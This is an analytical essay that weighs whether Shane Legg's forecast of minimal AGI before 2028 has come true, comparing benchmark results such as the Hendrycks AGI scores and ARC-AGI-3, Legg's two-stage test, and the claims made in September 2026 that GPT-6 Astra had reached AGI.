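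They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. Each is divided into narrower abilities with sample tasks, such as doing basic arithmetic or using a mouse to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. A system that can do everything on the list scores 100%, which counts as AGI. They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

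| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

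Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, meaning that neither could continually learn and keep new information. Developers work around this with very long contexts, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this hides the weakness and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience.

Equal weights can make the total misleading. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, however many points it earns for speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and compares models using different averages. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a total of 90%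 and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

This objection matters less for judging the forecast than it seems to, because a system can only reach 100% with full marks in every ability. A bigger problem is how high a standard 100% sets. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree implies. A system could fall short of that and still be at "roughly human level", so a score of 90% would not show that Legg's forecast had failed, though a score of 100% would be strong evidence that it had come true.

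People grade the systems by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition does not specify whether a system may rely on prompting to show an ability. The paper also finds that the systems scored in 2025 do not meet the well-educated-adult standard because their abilities are too uneven.

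That verdict is now out of date for the best systems. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. That year has passed, and they still list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website. Anyone can grade a newer model by their method, but the result would rest on that person's authority.

### The evidence on current systems

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. It compares Astra's results with many proposed tests, including the Levels of AGI, and concludes that no generally accepted test exists.

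Astra's results are impressive but uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. These figures are percentages of tasks solved, not percentiles among skilled adults, so even the highest doesn't place Astra at a particular level.

The most relevant result is from ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning that puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. The system has to work out the goal and how to reach it, and the number of actions it takes shows how much experience it needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline. According to the AGI Society, it needed fewer than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra therefore seems to have passed the human median on this kind of learning.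 But the test does not measure whether a system retains a skill weeks later, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. ARC Prize also warns against treating a top score as proof of AGI.

A judge also has to say exactly what is being tested, because the setup can change the score. On the same test, Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, and on that view the higher score is probably fairer.

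Legg comes closest to ruling on the Competent level in *From AGI to ASI*, where he, Genewein and colleagues write that current models are superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". They first published the paper in June 2026, before Astra's release, but the current text also mentions OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which OpenAI announced within days of Huang's and Brockman's claims. They therefore appear to have kept the remark after Astra's release. By their judgment, the forecast is still unfulfilled, but they do not say which tasks the models fail, so nobody else can check that judgment against the scale.

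## Judging the forecast by the minimal AGI test

In December 2025, the mathematician Hannah Fry interviewed Legg for *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast. In the interview, Legg already named some of the tasks that AI systems fail, described a test for AGI, and confirmed that the event in his forecast was "minimal AGI". His test is therefore the most direct way to judge the forecast as he has stated it since.

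### Minimal AGI, full AGI and superintelligence

Legg sets the bar for minimal AGI at the cognitive things people can typically do. He told Fry that a lower bar would let a system pass while failing at things people expect of one another. He didn't set it much higher because many people would then fail, and he takes it that people in general have general intelligence. He also gave Fry a version that is easier to apply, in which a minimal AGI no longer fails at cognitive tasks in ways that would be surprising in a person.

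Full AGI covers everything human minds can do, including the work of exceptional people who invent theories in physics, write great literature or compose symphonies. Legg distinguishes it from minimal AGI because developers might reproduce ordinary thinking without knowing how to reproduce that exceptional work.

Artificial superintelligence is a level above both. Legg told Fry that he had tried several times to define it and that every attempt had significant problems. Roughly, he means a system as general as an AGI that is far more capable than people can ever be.

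None of these levels depends on what AI does to the economy. Legg thinks of AGI as the moment in history when machine intelligence first belongs in a similar category to human intelligence. He doesn't expect minimal AGI to transform the world by itself, because it would match a typical person, not an Einstein. So if the economy looks much the same in 2028, that wouldn't show that his forecast had failed.

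### The two-stage test

Legg outlined the test to Patel in 2023. A system would first have to match people on a very broad set of tasks, and then people would look for typical human tasks that it fails. In 2025 he added that a single failure is enough to fail the test, that the search should last months, and that the searchers may look inside the system. He still left much for whoever runs the test to decide.

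The judge first has to assemble the tasks, perhaps thousands of them, though Legg conceded to Patel that no collection could ever be complete. The judge also has to decide which tasks count as cognitive. Legg gave Fry a rule of thumb for jobs that would also work here. If someone can do the work remotely on a laptop, with an ordinary screen, keyboard, camera, speaker and microphone, it is probably cognitive. By this rule, following a live video counts, but plumbing doesn't, and neither does cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which Fry mentioned as a test others had proposed.

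Next, the judge measures how well people do. Legg has not specified the typical person's age, schooling or nationality, or how many people must be able to do a task for it to count as typical. If half is enough, the test will include many tasks that the other half cannot do. Requiring 90% would make the test easier, because only nearly universal skills would remain.

The system then takes the same tasks, and a single failure disqualifies it. This rule is a problem because almost no person could meet it and qualify as generally intelligent. Suppose there are 2,000 tasks, 99% of people can do each one, and failures are independent. An average person would fail 20 tasks, and the chance of passing all 2,000 would be 0.99^2000, or about one in 500 million.

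Legg's remark about surprising failures suggests a more sensible reading. An occasional slip of the kind people make would not count against the system, but failing a task much more often than people do would. The judge would have to repeat each task several times and decide in advance how large a difference in failure rates matters. The judge would also have to set a time limit and decide whether the system may use notes, a calculator or a search engine, and whether the people in the comparison may use them too.

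If the system passes, a team starts looking for failures. Legg first suggested giving the team "a month or two", then "a few months". The system fails if the team finds one cognitive task that people can typically do and it cannot. The test includes this stage because developers can prepare for any fixed set of tasks. A specialised system can apparently do fairly well on a test of general reasoning. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny for a language model, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The previous year's winning score on the private version was 24.03%.

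The result of the search will depend on who takes part. Sceptics have a stronger motive than enthusiasts to find failures, so a search by enthusiasts would be much less convincing. Gary Marcus complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that enthusiasts had seen OpenAI's model before its release and sceptics had not. The team also needs the developer's cooperation to look inside a model that only the developer holds.

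Legg has not named anyone to declare the search over. In 2023 he told Patel that once the team could find no failures, he would say "Okay, we're probably there", which suggests that he saw himself as the judge. He also did not say what happens if the developer repairs each failure as the team finds it. The fairest rule would be to freeze the system at the start and begin a new search after any repair. The arrival date would then be when the developer finished the frozen system, so a system finished in November 2027 would have arrived before 2028 even if the team only finished searching, having found no failures, in February 2028.

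### Whether "minimal" lowered the bar

Legg's definition of AGI hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, so he did not make his forecast easier to meet in those years, though the word "minimal" might suggest that he eased it as the deadline approached. He introduced "minimal AGI" to Fry as another name for what he already meant by AGI.

The earlier record is less clear, but parts of it also count against the charge. In a 2011 LessWrong interview, Legg called "human level" a vague term, so he never claimed to have fixed a higher standard. When asked how quickly a human-level AGI might improve itself, he said the people who understood how it worked would probably have to scale it up first. A machine as good as the best researchers could presumably do that work itself, so he seems to have had a less capable machine in mind.

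The 2025 test is stricter than Legg's 2011 standard in one respect. In 2011 he had no doubt that a machine would be "sub human" at some things. Under the 2025 test, a machine fails if it is worse than people at even one typical task.

On the other hand, Legg didn't use the word "minimal" in his early forecasts, or mention a typical person or any test. He came closest in the 2011 interview, when he was asked for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years. He said researchers would be "getting close" when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding between them. That milestone would be a sign of progress, but he didn't describe how to recognise human-level AI itself. Someone who read "roughly human level AGI" in 2009 could reasonably have expected a machine that could do a scientist's job.

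Legg told Fry that the forecast was on his blog from 2009, as though he had meant minimal AGI all along. He may have, but the blog post does not show it. The evidence suggests that he made a vague target more definite, with little sign that he lowered it. The minimal AGI test is a fair way to judge his forecasts since 2023, but for the 2009 forecast it is only a plausible interpretation that he supplied later.

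### The dispute of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

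Five days later, Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6* that Huang had gone further, declaring that AGI had arrived. Huang had a commercial interest in the claim because OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips.

Legg told the *Financial Times* that such declarations were premature. According to 凤凰网's summary of the interview, he pointed out that OpenAI had defined AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. He said it was unclear whether Astra met that standard, and that in his view it did not. The most relevant evidence would be Astra's score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks, but the company did not report one, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

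Legg's denial that OpenAI had reached AGI carries some weight because agreeing would have made his forecast come true early. But he also works for one of OpenAI's main competitors, which would not want OpenAI to reach AGI first.

That same week, Legg put his name to a different definition. He, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society, launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, they reserve the term AGI in their opening essay for systems with all of the human brain's cognitive abilities. "All" more naturally includes what exceptional brains can do, which makes the definition closer to full AGI. It could also mean only the capabilities that nearly every brain has, such as learning and memory.

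A judge who relies on Legg's word therefore has to check which definition of AGI he is using. If he said that a system had all the capabilities of the human brain, that system would also be a minimal AGI, and his forecast would have come true. If he said only that AGI had not arrived, the forecast might still have come true, because a system can be a minimal AGI without being a full one.

Despite this, his statements in September 2026 make it fairly clear that he thought minimal AGI had not yet arrived. He gave the *Financial Times* a probability that it would arrive in the future, and he and his co-directors wrote that AI systems still failed at some basic tasks. They expected developers to fix these failures soon.

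### How the systems of late 2026 would do

Nobody appears to have put any system through both stages of Legg's test. Anyone judging the forecast can still check how much remains of each weakness he named in 2025.

One weakness was visual reasoning. AI systems recognised objects well, but Legg thought they were unreliable when they had to reason about a scene. People understand, for example, that a blue car may look smaller than a red one only because it is further away, and they can count the lines that meet at a point in a network diagram. The other weakness was continual learning, or picking up new skills over an extended period. Legg's example was a new employee, who doesn't know everything on the first day but is expected to learn.

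The most useful recent results with a human baseline come from ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The games require only basic knowledge, and ARC Prize reports that people can solve all of them. They resemble the milestone Legg named in 2011. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol still scored poorly on these games in July 2026, even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. When OpenAI let Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, Sol solved all six levels of that game.

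The scores have risen a lot since July, but they still depend on the setup. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapter also preserves the model's reasoning. ARC Prize published the newest results on 4 December, and Faisal reports the last three rows.

| Model | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
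| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter seems fair for Legg's purpose, because people don't lose their train of thought between moves. With it, the best models have probably passed this part of the first stage. A strict judge could still object to the September result, because on 4% of levels GPT-6 Astra was no more efficient than the median person and may have been less so. Those levels could matter if the judge scores efficiency and a single failure means failing the test, but not if solving the game is enough.

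ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence about the two gaps. Its games are abstract, so a perfect score does not show whether a model can judge the size of a distant car. Questions like that would be easy to add to the first stage, but learning is harder to test. In 2023 Legg told Patel that models had something like working memory, in their context, and something like long-term knowledge, which they acquired slowly in training. They lacked episodic memory, which lies between the two in people and lets someone hear a name today and remember it tomorrow. Preserving a model's reasoning during a game mostly extends its working memory.

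A search team could probe this gap by teaching a system an invented card game on Monday and playing it again on Friday. The result might depend on whether the system is allowed to reread its notes. People may take notes too, but they don't need them for a simple game. No published study appears to compare current models with ordinary people on learning over days or weeks, and that comparison is the most important missing evidence.

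Meanwhile, AI has achieved things that Legg associates with full AGI. In 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and OpenAI's AI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Very few people could do such work. But as examples of what the systems can do at their best, the proofs don't show that AI has reached minimal AGI, which depends on the ordinary tasks it does worst.

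Legg told Fry that AI would reach professional level and beyond in areas such as coding and mathematics while developers were still working through a long tail of ordinary weaknesses. A full AGI must also be a minimal AGI, but AI can gain some of the abilities required for full AGI before it has all those required for minimal AGI. If the ordinary weaknesses are the last to be fixed, full AGI could follow minimal AGI in much less than the three to six years he expected.

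ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027, to test whether systems can create new ideas. The test will be useful for studying exceptional ability, but it is unlikely to show whether systems still lack any typical human ability.

### Why tests of professional work answer a different question

Some of the best evidence that AI still falls short of people comes from paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the results are at least as good as a professional's. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

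These results are relevant to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work, and to Competent AGI, which compares systems with skilled adults. They are little help in judging whether a system is a minimal AGI. Failing at this work doesn't rule it out, because most people could not complete a professional animator's project or do Epoch AI's research either, and Legg set his bar so that such people would pass it. A system could also deliver excellent freelance work and still fall short of minimal AGI because it can't count the lines in a diagram.

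A test of work could be relevant if it measured how well the system learns a job compared with ordinary people. The judge would give the system and a group of ordinary beginners the same several weeks of training in work that can be done on a laptop, then compare their progress. If the beginners learned the job and the system did not, the system would fail Legg's test, however well it did on projects that experienced professionals do.
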